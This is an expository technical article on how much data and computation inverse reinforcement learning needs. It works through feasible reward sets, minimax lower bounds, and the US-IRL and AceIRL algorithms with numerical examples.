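# How much data and computation inverse reinforcement learning needs

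## The inverse problem and how its cost is counted

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a formula for reward, and a program learns by trial and error to act so that it collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with an expert's behaviour and tries to find a reward that accounts for it. This approach is attractive when nobody can write down a good formula. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) note in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people are uncomfortable describing their intent and much more comfortable demonstrating it. Applications include robotics, navigation, medical decisions and game playing.

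Inverse reinforcement learning requires scarce expert time, trials on a robot or in a simulator, and computation to process the results. Mathematical work studies how much of each is needed to guarantee success, and most of the results about recovering rewards date from 2021 or later.

### Decisions without a reward

IRL is modeled with a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions. It has S states, A actions and a horizon of H decisions per episode. Taking action a in state s at step h leads to state s' with probability p_h(s'|s,a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state, action and step. An MDP usually also includes a reward, but in IRL the reward is not given.

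A reward function r attaches a number r_h(s,a), here always between −1 and 1, to every state, action and step, which makes SAH numbers in all. A policy π gives the probability π_h(a|s) of each action in each state at each step, and π^E stands for the expert's policy. Three quantities measure how good a policy is under a given reward. The value V_h(s) is the expected sum of rewards from step h to the end, starting in s and following π. The Q-function Q_h(s,a) is the same sum when the first action is a and π takes over afterwards. The Bellman equation links them:

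Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + E[V_{h+1}(s')], with V_{H+1} = 0,

where the expectation runs over the next state. The advantage is the difference Q_h(s,a) − V_h(s), and a positive advantage means that switching to a for one step would beat the policy. A policy is optimal when no action has a positive advantage in any state at any step. That includes states the policy never visits, a stricter demand than the textbook definition but a common one in IRL, as Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, point out.

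### The rewards that explain an expert

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They characterised the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal and found that this set is large, a problem they called degeneracy. More data about the expert does not solve it, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress and Russell had already noted in 1998. The simplest example is the zero reward, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any expert's behaviour without giving the learner any information.

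Ng and Russell handled the ambiguity with a heuristic that chooses a reward separating the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. Many later algorithms have their own selection rules. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) instead studies the whole set of rewards that could explain the expert's behavior. This set, now called the feasible reward set, contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal in the given environment. The paper analyzes how errors about the expert and the environment distort the set.

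Its explicit form takes a few lines to derive. Suppose r is feasible. Every action that the expert ever takes in state s at step h must then be worth exactly V_h(s), because an expert who sometimes took a worse one would not be optimal. Any other action falls short of V_h(s) by some amount A_h(s,a) ≥ 0. (With a subscript, A_h is this shortfall; plain A remains the number of actions.) Writing 1{…} for a quantity that equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise,

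Q_h(s,a) = V_h(s) − A_h(s,a)·1{expert never plays a in s}.

The Bellman equation gives r_h(s,a) = Q_h(s,a) − E[V_{h+1}(s')], and substitution yields

r_h(s,a) = −A_h(s,a)·1{expert never plays a in s} + V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s')].

The converse also holds. If r is computed from the formula using any nonnegative A_h and any V_h with V_{H+1} = 0, then working back from the last step to the first shows that V_h is the expert's value under r and that no action has a positive advantage. The formula therefore generates exactly the feasible rewards, once those with values outside −1 to 1 are excluded. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022), which introduced the AceIRL algorithm, has a plus sign on the last term, but its own proof starts from the same Bellman equation, which gives a minus.

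Over an episode, the terms V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s')] telescope, so their expected total is V_1 at the start state, whatever policy produced the episode. They can therefore change every entry of the reward without changing which policy is best. Only the shortfalls A_h reflect the expert's choices, and even they are only constrained to be nonnegative. If the expert always plays one action per state and step, the formula has SH free values and S(A−1)H free shortfalls, for a total of SAH, which is also the number of entries in the reward. Complete knowledge of such an expert therefore doesn't reduce the dimension of the space of candidate rewards, and only restricts that space with S(A−1)H linear inequalities.

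With rewards between −1 and 1, V_h lies within H − h + 1 of zero, and a shortfall can be twice that. Metelli and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both give H − h + 1 as the limit for A_h too. But if the expert's action at the last step has reward 1 and another action has reward −1, the shortfall is 2, while the stated limit is 1. The factor of two matters when checking constants but does not change how the bounds grow.

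### One choice between left and right

Take an episode of two steps. At the first, the expert chooses between left and right. Left leads to an upper room or a lower room with even odds, and right leads to the upper room with probability 0.6. At the second step the episode ends with reward u in the upper room or d in the lower one, whatever the action. Write r_L and r_R for the rewards of the first move itself. The expert goes right, so a reward is feasible when

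r_R + 0.6u + 0.4d ≥ r_L + 0.5u + 0.5d, that is, r_R − r_L + 0.1(u − d) ≥ 0.

The left-hand side of the shorter inequality is the shortfall A_1 of going left, as the explicit form requires. With the misprinted plus sign, the condition would be r_R − r_L − 0.1(u − d) ≥ 0. That would rule out the most natural explanation, a reward of 1 for the upper room, −1 for the lower room and 0 for the first move.

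Now suppose the learner wrongly believes that right leads to the upper room with probability 0.4. By coincidence, this gives it the same wrong condition as before. The results for four candidate rewards are as follows.

| r_R | r_L | u | d | Shortfall of left, true probability 0.6 | Shortfall of left, estimate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (feasible) | 0 (feasible) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 (feasible) | −0.2 (not feasible) |
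| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.2 (not feasible) | 0.2 (feasible) |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.3 (feasible) | 0.7 (feasible) |

The zero reward satisfies the inequality for any probabilities, since both sides are zero. The last row describes an expert who dislikes the upper room but likes the act of going right even more, and no amount of watching this expert would rule that out.

In general, an error of Δ in the probability moves the boundary, measured along r_R − r_L, by Δ times the gap between u and d. Here that shift is at most 2Δ. In a longer episode, u and d become sums of rewards over the remaining H − h steps, so the same error can move the boundary by up to 2Δ(H − h). Metelli and colleagues build their lower bound for estimating the feasible set on this amplification. The shift is still proportional to the error. The reward in the second row drops out of the estimated set, but raising r_R by 0.1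 and lowering r_L by 0.1 restores it.

That repair is available only because the reward may depend on the action. Rewards that depend on the state alone are common in the field. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive Ng and Russell's condition for them. The immediate reward cancels, so the expert's action must lead to at least as high an expected next value as any other. In the example, r_R equals r_L and the condition reduces to (p − 0.5)(u − d) ≥ 0, where p is the chance that right leads upstairs. If p is 0.501, the feasible rewards are those with u ≥ d, but a learner that estimates p as 0.499 will conclude that they are those with u ≤ d. The reward with u = 1 and d = −1 is then one unit away from the nearest reward in the estimated set (u = d = 0), and this distance does not shrink with the error as long as the estimate is on the wrong side of one half. Metelli and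 colleagues prove the same failure with a similar two-step construction, which is why their guarantees cover rewards that may vary with state, action and step.

Errors about the expert matter differently, because the formula depends on whether the expert ever plays an action, not on how often. If the expert in the example went left even one time in a hundred, left would have to be exactly as good as right, and the inequality would become an equation. If the expert never randomises and the learner can query any state, one query per state and step is enough to identify the expert's policy, for a total of HS queries.

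### Two goals and three costs

The goal may be to recover the expert's reward function, or only to find a policy that performs as well as the expert's. Abbeel and Ng (2004) separated these goals in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm may never find the expert's reward function, but its policy performs close to the expert under that unknown reward. Formally, the second goal is a policy whose value at the start state, under the expert's true reward, is at most ε below the expert's. Behavioural cloning pursues this goal without inferring a reward, by using supervised learning to learn the expert's actions from demonstrations.

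Rewards are useful when the environment changes. Suppose somebody rebuilds the house so that left leads to the upper room nine times in ten. A copy of the expert still goes right. The reward in the table's second row now makes left the better choice, while the one in the fourth row still favours right, even though both explained the old behaviour perfectly. So a guarantee about the feasible set is not a guarantee about the particular reward a user picks from it. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that a well-chosen reward, sometimes one from outside the set, can serve an application better than an arbitrary member. The ambiguity remains even with better data. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) intersects the constraints from several imperfect demonstrators, which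 can only shrink the set, and still needs a strategy for choosing among the remaining rewards.

The error ε has different units for the two goals. For the feasible set, it usually limits the error in any single entry of the reward, while for performance it limits the loss in total value over an episode. Metelli and colleagues show that if every entry is within ε, a policy that is optimal for the recovered reward loses at most 2Hε in total value under the true one. With H = 100, an accuracy of 0.01 per entry guarantees only that the loss will not exceed 2.

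Reaching either goal takes expert demonstrations, environment interactions and computation. An expert demonstration is a recorded trajectory of the expert's states and actions. An environment interaction is a step or an episode that the learner takes itself, without the expert. Computation is the work done on the data afterwards. A bound on one of these can look excellent because the analysis requires more of another. Many IRL algorithms propose a candidate reward, find a good policy for it, compare that policy with the expert and repeat. Finding the policy is the inner RL problem, and Metelli and colleagues remark that older analyses somewhat hide the resources it takes. Some assume that the transition probabilities are known and solve the problem by dynamic programming, a backward pass through the steps. The pass takes on the order of HS²A operations for each candidate reward, which is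 a billion for 1,000 states (S), 10 actions (A) and 100 steps (H). Other analyses call an unspecified reinforcement learning algorithm and leave its interactions out of the total.

### What the learner may ask, and what a bound promises

The amount of data a learner needs depends on how it can collect that data. With a generative model, the learner chooses any state and action, and a simulator returns a sampled next state. In the version that Metelli and colleagues analyse, each query also returns an action sampled from the expert, so the number of queries covers data from both the environment and the expert.

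A forward model gives the learner less access to the environment, because it can only play episodes from the start state and must reach a distant state to observe it. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent standing where four paths meet, which can learn what a path is like only by walking it. This weakens the possible guarantees, since no algorithm can guarantee an accurate reward at a state that is almost unreachable. The natural measure is then the average error over the states a policy visits, for the policy that makes this average largest. Forward-model results often count whole episodes of H steps each, so a bound of 1,000 episodes at H = 100 means 100,000 transitions.

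With offline data, the learner has a fixed dataset and no further interaction with the environment. Zhao and colleagues study the case where the states in the dataset come from some earlier behaviour, possibly the expert's own. In the two-step example, demonstrations from an expert who always goes right contain no information about where left leads. The reward with u = 1 and d = −1 is feasible only if left reaches the upper room at most 60 per cent of the time, and the learner cannot determine whether this holds from any number of demonstrations by this expert.

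Most results on these requirements are probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees, which state that the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Estimating the single probability in the example shows how the two parameters affect the number of queries. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) queries are enough for this guarantee. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 18,400 queries. Halving ε quadruples the number, while reducing δ to 0.0005 at the original ε raises it only to about 41,500. The factor 1/ε² and the logarithm of 1/δ recur in many of the bounds for whole environments, where S, A and H multiply them.

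A PAC guarantee for one algorithm gives an upper bound on the number of samples the problem requires. A minimax lower bound is a number of samples that every algorithm needs on at least one problem in a class. When the two bounds match up to constant and logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve the worst case by more than those factors, though one may still do much better on easy problems.

In reward-free exploration, an idea from ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner first explores without a reward. It must explore well enough to later compute a near-optimal policy for any reward it is given, without returning to the environment. Metelli and colleagues observe that IRL has much the same two phases, with computing the feasible set in place of planning. Zhao and colleagues build their algorithm for unknown environments on a reduction to reward-free exploration. The approach also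 applies to the inner RL problem, where the candidate rewards aren't known in advance. After one sufficiently thorough round of exploration, each new candidate requires computation but no further interaction with the environment.

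## A lower bound for recovering every compatible reward

A learner that wants the whole feasible reward set must know the environment well enough to judge any reward that anybody might propose. In 2023 Metelli and colleagues proved how expensive this is with a generative model. Some environments force every algorithm to make on the order of

H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε²

queries before it can promise, with probability 1 − δ, that no entry of the reward is off by more than ε. Each query returns one sampled next state. When the transition probabilities do not vary with the step, H³ drops to H². The logarithm is natural, here and below. The theorem hands the learner the expert's policy for free, so the whole cost comes from the environment. A plain algorithm that queries everything equally often has a cost that grows at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

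### How far apart two sets of rewards are

For a single reward, an error of ε means that the largest difference in any entry is ε. For sets of rewards, Metelli and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance, which is the larger of two numbers. The first is the largest distance from any reward in the true set to the closest reward in the estimated set. The second is the same quantity with the two sets swapped. If the Hausdorff distance is small, every reward that explains the expert's behavior is close to one in the estimated set, and every estimated reward is close to one that explains the behavior.

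Earlier analyses fixed one reference reward in each set and measured its distance from the other set. The Hausdorff distance is the largest such distance over all rewards in both sets, so a guarantee for it implies the older guarantee. This stricter requirement also causes the extra S in the bound.

Estimating the set from data makes sense only if similar problems have similar feasible sets, and the 2023 paper proves that they do. The Hausdorff distance is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of

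(H − h + 1) · (expert error + Σ |p_h(s'|s,a) − p̂_h(s'|s,a)|).

Here p̂ is the estimated transition probability, and the sum runs over next states. The expert error is 1 if the learner is wrong about whether the expert ever plays the action, and 0 otherwise. This kind of bound, where the output changes at most in proportion to the change in the input, is called Lipschitz continuity.

The proof starts from the explicit form of a feasible reward, with its shortfalls A_h and values V_h. It keeps both and replaces the true transition probabilities with the estimated ones. The resulting reward is feasible for the estimated problem, and if the expert is known, each entry changes only by the error in the expected value of V_{h+1}. Let m be the size of the largest change. The new reward may lie outside the range from −1 to 1. In one example with H = 10, an entry falls to −9. Earlier error analyses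 did not correct for this. Metelli and colleagues divide the whole reward by 1 + m to bring it back into range. Scaling by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so the reward stays feasible, and its total distance from the original is at most 2m/(1 + m).

In the earlier two-room example, going right led to the upper room with probability 0.6, but the learner believed it was 0.4. The absolute differences between the true and believed probabilities sum to 0.4 over the two rooms, so ρ = 0.8 and the theorem guarantees a distance of at most 0.89. The true distance is 2/11, or about 0.18. The hardest reward to repair has u = 1, d = −1 and r_R lower than r_L by 0.2, and changing each of the four numbers by 2/11 repairs it.

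### Restrictions that break the guarantee

Many IRL methods restrict the set of rewards in advance, and three common restrictions break this continuity. One is to require that the reward depend only on the state. In the earlier two-room example, which uses this restriction, a tiny error in a probability near one half leaves the two sets a full unit apart.

Rewards that must stay the same at every step fail for a less obvious reason. Consider an episode of two steps that starts in state s₀, with a second state s₁ that no action leaves. In s₀ the expert plays X at the first step and Y at the second. Nothing follows the second step, so Y must pay at least as much as X. The expert's preference for X at the first step then needs another explanation, and the only one available is that X changes the chance of staying in s₀. Say that this chance is one half under Y and one half plus η under X. Writing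 r(X) and r(Y) for the rewards in s₀, and r(s₁) for the reward in s₁, the expert's first choice is optimal when

r(X) − r(Y) + η(r(Y) − r(s₁)) ≥ 0.

When η is slightly positive but the learner's estimate of it is slightly negative, the true problem requires r(Y) ≥ r(s₁), while the estimated problem requires r(Y) ≤ r(s₁). A reward with r(Y) = 1, r(s₁) = 0.5 and r(X) = 1 − η/3 is feasible in the true problem. The nearest reward in the estimated set must have r(Y) = r(s₁) = 0.75, which is 0.25 away however small the error in η.

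The remaining restriction requires every action the expert avoids to be worse by at least a fixed margin β. Suppose the expert's action leads to a good state with probability 0.51 and the alternative does so with probability 0.5, and the agent then stays in whichever state it reaches for 100 steps. With rewards of 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, the expert's action gains 0.02 more per step than the alternative, or 2 in total. The immediate rewards of the two actions can add another 2, so a margin of β = 4 is just achievable. A learner that estimates 0.5 instead of 0.51 finds no difference in future reward between the actions. The largest margin it can explain is then 2, so its feasible set for β = 4 is empty.

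Metelli and colleagues conclude that a learner cannot efficiently recover these restricted sets by estimating the transition probabilities. They add that state-only rewards may still be learnable in some other way. Their lower bound concerns the unrestricted set, where the continuity theorem holds.

### One unusual action among many

The lower bound combines two families of environments that are hard for different reasons. One gives the log(1/δ) in the formula, and the other gives the S.

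The log(1/δ) term comes from a set of environments in which the agent waits in a start state for a random time, then moves to one of many ordinary states with equal probability. From there it moves to one of two end states and stays until the episode finishes. The expert always plays the same action, a₀. In the base environment, every action in an ordinary state leads to each end state with probability ½. Each of the other environments changes this for only one action a*, in one state at one step h, which leads to the "plus" end state with probability ½ + η.

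The difference matters because some reward is feasible only if the unusual action exists. Let the plus state give a reward of −1 per step and the other end state give 1. Let a* give an immediate reward of 1 and a₀ give 1 − 2η(H − h). If a* leads to the plus state more often, its expected reward over the remaining steps is 2η(H − h) lower than a₀'s, so the two actions tie and the expert's choice is optimal. If a* is an ordinary action, its expected total reward is higher than a₀'s, so this reward is not feasible, and the closest feasible reward is η(H − h) away. If η is chosen so that this distance is always at least 2ε, no estimated set can be closer than ε to both true sets, so the learner has to find out which environment it is in.

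The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality says how much data that takes. For two probability distributions P and Q and any event B,

P(B) + Q(not B) ≥ ½ exp(−KL(P, Q)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the data. Let P be the distribution of the learner's data when no unusual action exists, and Q the distribution when one exists at a particular place. Let B be the event that the learner decides the data came from Q. The left side is the sum of the two error probabilities, which a PAC guarantee limits to at most 2δ. Each query at that place adds at most 8η² to the divergence, and queries elsewhere add nothing because their results have the same distribution in both cases. The learner therefore needs at least log(1/(4δ))/(8η²) queries at that place.

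An algorithm that doesn't know where to look must make this many queries at every candidate place. The waiting time in the start state spreads the candidates over about half the steps of the episode and leaves the other half to amplify the difference, so there are on the order of SAH places. Each needs on the order of H² log(1/δ)/ε² queries, because η is proportional to ε/H, and the total is on the order of SAH³ log(1/δ)/ε². If transitions do not vary with the step, an unusual action is unusual at every step, and one query informs the learner about all of them. There are then only on the order of SA places, and the bound contains H² instead of H³.

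### Where the extra factor S comes from

The environments that produce the S term have the same waiting stage, but each action now leads to one of K next states, where K is proportional to S. The expert's action reaches all K with equal probability. Every other action reaches next state k with probability (1 + ηv_k)/K, where each v_k is 1 or −1 and they sum to zero. The vector v therefore makes half of the next states slightly more likely than the other half. Each combination of action, state and step has its own v.

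To recover the feasible set, the learner must find these patterns. The reward that exposes a pattern is −1 in the states the action makes more likely and 1 in the states it makes less likely, so the action's expected future reward is as low as possible. The expert can then rationally avoid the action even if its immediate reward is somewhat higher. Under another pattern, the same reward would lower the action's value less, so it would not explain the expert's behaviour. A packing argument, which selects many patterns that all differ substantially from one another, yields at least 2^(K/5) candidates. The main text rounds this to about 2^K, but the important point is that the exponent grows in proportion to S.

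By Fano's inequality, if one of M equally likely hypotheses is true and the data carry information I about which one, any method errs with probability at least 1 − (I + log 2)/log M. Here log M is proportional to S, and each query adds at most 2η² to I, so a learner needs on the order of S/η² queries for each state, action and step. With η again proportional to ε/H, the total is on the order of S²AH³/ε².

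The same factor appears when we consider the learner's estimates. The number of queries needed to estimate the expected value of one fixed, bounded function V of the next state doesn't depend on how many next states are possible. But the Hausdorff distance covers every feasible reward, so the estimate must be accurate even for the V that gives the largest error. Suppose there are 100 equally likely next states and the learner makes 10,000 queries. For a fixed V with values of 1 and −1, the error in its expectation is typically about 0.01. If V is instead chosen afterwards to equal 1 wherever the estimated probability is too high and −1 wherever it is too low, the error is about 0.08. Reducing this error to 0.01 takes about 64 times as many queries, and this multiple grows in proportion to S.

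The environment has S²AH transition probabilities, so S²AH³/ε² queries amount to H²/ε² for each one. Recovering every compatible reward takes about as many queries as learning the full transition table. The confidence term hardly matters by comparison. With 100 states and the constants in the preprint, the log(1/δ) term exceeds the S term only when δ is below about 10⁻¹⁷.

### Uniform sampling and its stopping rule

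The matching algorithm, US-IRL, makes no attempt to choose its queries cleverly. In each round it queries every action in every state at every step once and updates the estimated probabilities. It then computes an error bound for each entry,

2(H − h + 1)√(2β/n), with β = log(SAH/δ) + (S − 1) log(e(1 + n/(S − 1))),

where n is the number of rounds so far. The algorithm stops when every bound is at most ε, and its output is the feasible set of the estimated environment. The output is a list of linear constraints, so this method has no inner RL problem to solve while it collects data.

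The error bound starts from the fact that, with high probability, the KL divergence between the estimated and true distributions stays below β/n in every round. By Pinsker's inequality, the sum of absolute differences between the distributions is then at most √(2β/n), and the continuity theorem converts this into a bound on the Hausdorff distance. Solving for n gives about 8H²β/ε² queries per entry. Since β is of order log(1/δ) + S, up to a logarithm, the total over SAH entries has the same form as the lower bound. Directing queries to promising places can therefore reduce the number of queries by at most constant and logarithmic factors in the worst case, because the unusual action could be anywhere.

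An unknown expert that never randomises adds only the HS queries mentioned earlier. If the expert does randomise, Metelli and colleagues assume it plays each of its actions with at least some known probability π_min. An action with probability 0.01 stays unseen through n visits with probability 0.99ⁿ, which takes about 460 visits to fall below 0.01. Missing the action puts the estimated set at a distance of 1 from the true one, so the bound for this part does not depend on the accuracy ε. That lower bound is SH log(1/δ)/(8 log(1/(1 − π_min))), or about 115,000 queries for 100 states, 20 steps, δ = 0.01 and π_min = 0.01. It grows without limit as π_min approaches zero, so without the assumption no finite number of queries is enough.

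### The bounds in numbers

The preprint gives explicit constants. Its lower bound is

(1/1024) · (H³SA/ε²) · (½ log(1/δ) + S/5),

and its upper bound for US-IRL is

(8H³SA/ε²) · (log(SAH/δ) + (S − 1)C),

where C is a logarithmic term. For S = 100, A = 10, H = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the factor H³SA/ε² equals 8 × 10⁸. The bracket in the lower bound is 22.3. In the upper bound C is 12.3 and the bracket is about 1,234.

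| Quantity | Queries |
|---|---|
| Lower bound, proof for the unusual action alone | 5.6 × 10⁶ |
| Lower bound, full formula in the preprint | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| Upper bound, preprint | 7.9 × 10¹² |
| US-IRL, stopping rule solved numerically | 1.05 × 10¹³ |
| Upper bound, published version | 2.1 × 10¹³ |

The two preprint formulas differ by a factor of about 450,000. At a million queries per second, the lower query count would take 17 seconds and the upper one three months.

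Neither number is quite reliable. About nine tenths of the 1.7 × 10⁷ comes from the S term, and the preprint's proof of that term requires a horizon of at least 131 steps. In the published version, Metelli and colleagues state the theorem without constants and only for ε up to 1/64, because at larger ε the construction would need rewards below −1. The printed constant for the S term, 1/5,120, is also too large, since the last line of the derivation supports a value nearer 1/2,600,000. None of this changes how the bound grows with S, A, H or ε. For this example, though, the proof establishes only the 5.6 × 10⁶ queries that come from the unusual action, 644 at each of 8,640 places.

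US-IRL's stopping rule depends only on the number of rounds, so the algorithm always stops at the same point, which here is beyond the upper limit claimed in the preprint. The published version corrects this with a larger C. Many of the queries are still unnecessary, partly because the error bound must hold in every round at once, which adds a logarithm of the number of rounds. A learner that fixes the number of queries beforehand can use a standard inequality for the total error of an estimated distribution, and about 5 × 10¹¹ queries are then enough.

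The two bounds therefore match only in how they grow. Doubling the horizon multiplies both by about eight, and halving ε multiplies both by about four. No algorithm can replace the S² by S^1.5 for every environment, but an algorithm that needed a thousand times fewer queries than US-IRL on a problem of this size would not contradict the theorem. The lower bound also relies on environments built to be hard, and Metelli and colleagues leave open what a bound that adapts to the difficulty of the given problem would look like.

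### Accuracy in value costs more

Estimating each reward entry to within ε guarantees only that the resulting policy loses at most 2Hε in value. To guarantee a loss of at most ε, the learner must estimate each entry to within ε/(2H). The number of queries grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so the upper bound rises by a factor of 4H², to order H⁵SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε². In the example, the factor is 1,600, and US-IRL would need more than 10¹⁶ queries.

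This result comes from one particular argument, which assumes that the errors in all entries push in the same direction at every step. A direct analysis of value might do better. The same conversion does not turn the lower bound into one for value accuracy, because a learner could in principle find good policies without knowing every entry so precisely. Metelli and colleagues leave such bounds to future work.

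The same caution applies to their comparison with reward-free exploration. They describe their lower bound as higher than the known one for that problem, which is of order H²SA(H log(1/δ) + S)/ε², because their S term has one more factor of H. But in reward-free exploration ε limits the loss in value and the bound counts whole episodes, so the powers of H in the two formulas measure different things.

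### Two earlier bounds on narrower problems

In 2021, Metelli and colleagues gave the first upper bound for estimating the feasible set. The same paper introduced TRAVEL, an algorithm that actively chooses its queries and aims for rewards that transfer to a different environment. For uniform sampling, the bound is of order γ²SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) queries to a generative model, up to logarithmic factors. Episodes have no fixed end, so a discount factor γ below 1 gives later rewards less weight, and 1/(1 − γ) roughly corresponds to the horizon. The error ε is measured in the Q-function, in units of value.

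Replacing 1/(1 − γ) with H turns the 2021 guarantee into H⁴SA/ε². The 2023 bound for transitions that do not vary with the step has a factor of H² for accuracy in reward, and converting to accuracy in value contributes another factor of H², for H⁴ again. The visible difference is the extra factor of S in the 2023 bound. The 2021 guarantee avoids this factor by fixing the reference rewards in advance, so the learner needs the expected value of only one V. Lindner and colleagues adapted the 2021 analysis to a finite horizon before turning to AceIRL, which works without a generative model.

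An earlier paper, *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021), gives a lower bound for a different task. It bounds the data a learner needs to find one reward that makes the expert's policy the only optimal one. It assumes two actions, discounting, rewards that depend only on the state, and a fixed margin β by which the expert's action must beat the other in every state. The feasible set can jump under two of these restrictions, but this does not undermine the result, because the task does not require estimating the set.

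Their proof also uses Fano's inequality, with a geometric construction in place of the patterns. The expert's action leads to every state with equal probability, and each problem in the collection has its own slightly different second action. The construction uses a spherical code, which is a set of points on a high-dimensional sphere with a minimum angle between any two. Each face of the solid that these points span defines a cone of rewards, and the reward at the cone's centre explains the expert in only one problem. The final bound uses the simplest such solid, which has S faces and so yields S problems. Identifying one of them takes log S of information, and each observed transition supplies an amount of order 1/S, so the number of observed transitions needed is of order S log S.

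This bound counts transitions along one observed trajectory, although the 2023 paper describes it as a number of trajectories. For 100 states, the formula implies that any method fails at least half the time with a trajectory of up to 47 steps. That is about 100,000 times smaller than the 5.6 × 10⁶ queries in the example above, mostly because choosing among S candidate problems is much easier than distinguishing exponentially many patterns for every state, action and step.

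Komanduru and Honorio also tested five existing IRL methods on simulated problems with seven states and seven actions. For these problems, their bound for a smaller margin, of order log S/(S²β²), is about 370 samples. All five methods succeeded less than half the time with about that many samples or fewer, and improved only with many more. The results are consistent with the bound but do not show that it is tight, since no method came close to succeeding with as few samples as the bound allows.

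## Exploring an unknown environment to infer rewards

With a forward model, the learner has to reach a state before it can learn anything there. Lindner and colleagues gave the first algorithm with a guarantee for this setting, AceIRL (Active exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning). Instead of producing demonstrations, the expert names the action they would take in each state the learner visits, and the learner is free to take a different one.

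For rewards between 0 and 1, and up to logarithmic factors, the published bound on AceIRL's cost is

H⁵SA/ε²

single steps, with ε measured in total value. Lindner and colleagues obtain the same order for uniform sampling with a generative model, so on paper the loss of the simulator costs nothing. Later work found faults in both the bound and the way it measures accuracy.

### Why the expert's advice is not enough

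In the Four Paths example, one path leads to a treasure and another to a carrot, and the expert recommends the path to the carrot. The expert may still prefer the treasure but know that its path is very hard to walk. Suppose a walker reaches the carrot nine times in ten and the treasure one time in ten. The advice then makes sense if the treasure is worth at most nine times as much as the carrot. If both paths were equally easy, the same advice would mean that the carrot is worth at least as much as the treasure. The learner cannot know which conclusion to draw until it has tried the paths.

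The learner does not have to know every part of the environment equally well, because an error at a state that agents rarely reach has little effect on a policy's value. Lindner and colleagues therefore define accuracy through policies. Each reward in the true feasible set must have a counterpart in the estimated set. If the learner computes an optimal policy for that counterpart in its estimated environment and follows it in the real one, it must lose at most ε in total value under the original reward. Each reward in the estimated set must likewise have a counterpart in the true set. Lindner and colleagues compare the first condition to recall, because it rules out missing rewards, and the second to precision, because it rules out spurious ones.

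### From visit counts to a route

AceIRL counts its visits to each action in each state at each step. From the count n it computes a width, which is meant to bound the error in that entry of the reward:

C_h(s,a) = (H − h + 1) · min(1, 2√(2ℓ/n)), with ℓ = log(24SAHn²/δ).

The factor H − h + 1 is the maximum reward available in the rest of the episode. The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Lindner and colleagues apply to the estimated transitions and the estimated expert policy.

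These widths shrink slowly. The simulated version of Four Paths has 41 states, 4 actions and 20 steps. With δ = 0.05, an entry needs about 200 visits before its width falls below the maximum. After 20,000 visits, the width at the first step is still 2.3, where the largest possible value is 20.

Errors accumulate over an episode, so AceIRL adds up the widths by working backwards from the last step:

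E_h(s,a) = min(H − h + 1, C_h(s,a) + Σ p̂(s'|s,a) · max E_{h+1}(s',a')), with E_{H+1} = 0.

The sum runs over next states s', and the maximum over the next action a'. This has the form of a Bellman equation with the width replacing the reward. The simpler version of the algorithm, AceIRL Greedy, explores with the policy that maximizes accumulated uncertainty, and any standard reinforcement learning method can compute that policy.

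In the earlier two-room house, suppose the learner has correctly estimated that left leads to the upper room with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.6. Suppose the widths are 0.3 for going left, 0.2 for going right, 0.1 in the upper room and 0.5 in the lower one. The bound for left is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the bound for right is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.46. The greedy learner goes left, both because it knows less about that move and because left leads more often to the lower room, which it knows less about.

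The algorithm stops when 4E is at most ε, where E is the largest bound at the start state. In the example 4E is 2.4, so exploration continues. The factor of four comes from comparing the learner's final policy with the truly optimal one. Replacing the real environment with the estimated one changes the value of each policy by at most E, and replacing the true reward with the estimated one changes it by at most E again. The learner's policy is at least as good as the truly optimal one under the estimated environment and reward, so its real loss is at most the sum of these four changes, 4E.

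The widths depend only on how often the learner has visited each part of the environment, not on what it learned from the expert there. AceIRL Greedy would therefore explore in a similar way without any information from the expert, and Lindner and colleagues note that it is essentially reward-free UCRL, an existing algorithm for reward-free exploration.

The H⁵ bound follows from how fast the widths shrink. Until the algorithm stops, its error bound at the start state exceeds ε/4, so the widths along each further episode must add up to at least a fixed fraction of ε. But each width shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n visits, so the widths along K episodes add up to at most on the order of H²√(SAK). Since this total must also be at least on the order of Kε, K is at most on the order of H⁴SA/ε². Each episode has H steps, so the total number of steps is at most on the order of H⁵SA/ε².

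### Planning a batch of episodes

In practice, updating the exploration policy after every episode can require a lot of computation or be impossible. AceIRL instead plays a batch of N_E episodes with one policy and then updates its estimates. Greedy exploration works poorly with batches. For example, if two equally uncertain paths have 10 visits each and the batch has 200 episodes, a greedy policy may send all 200 down one path. The confidence interval for that path narrows by a factor of about 4.6, but the other path stays as uncertain as before. If each path gets 100 episodes, both intervals narrow by a factor of about 3.3.

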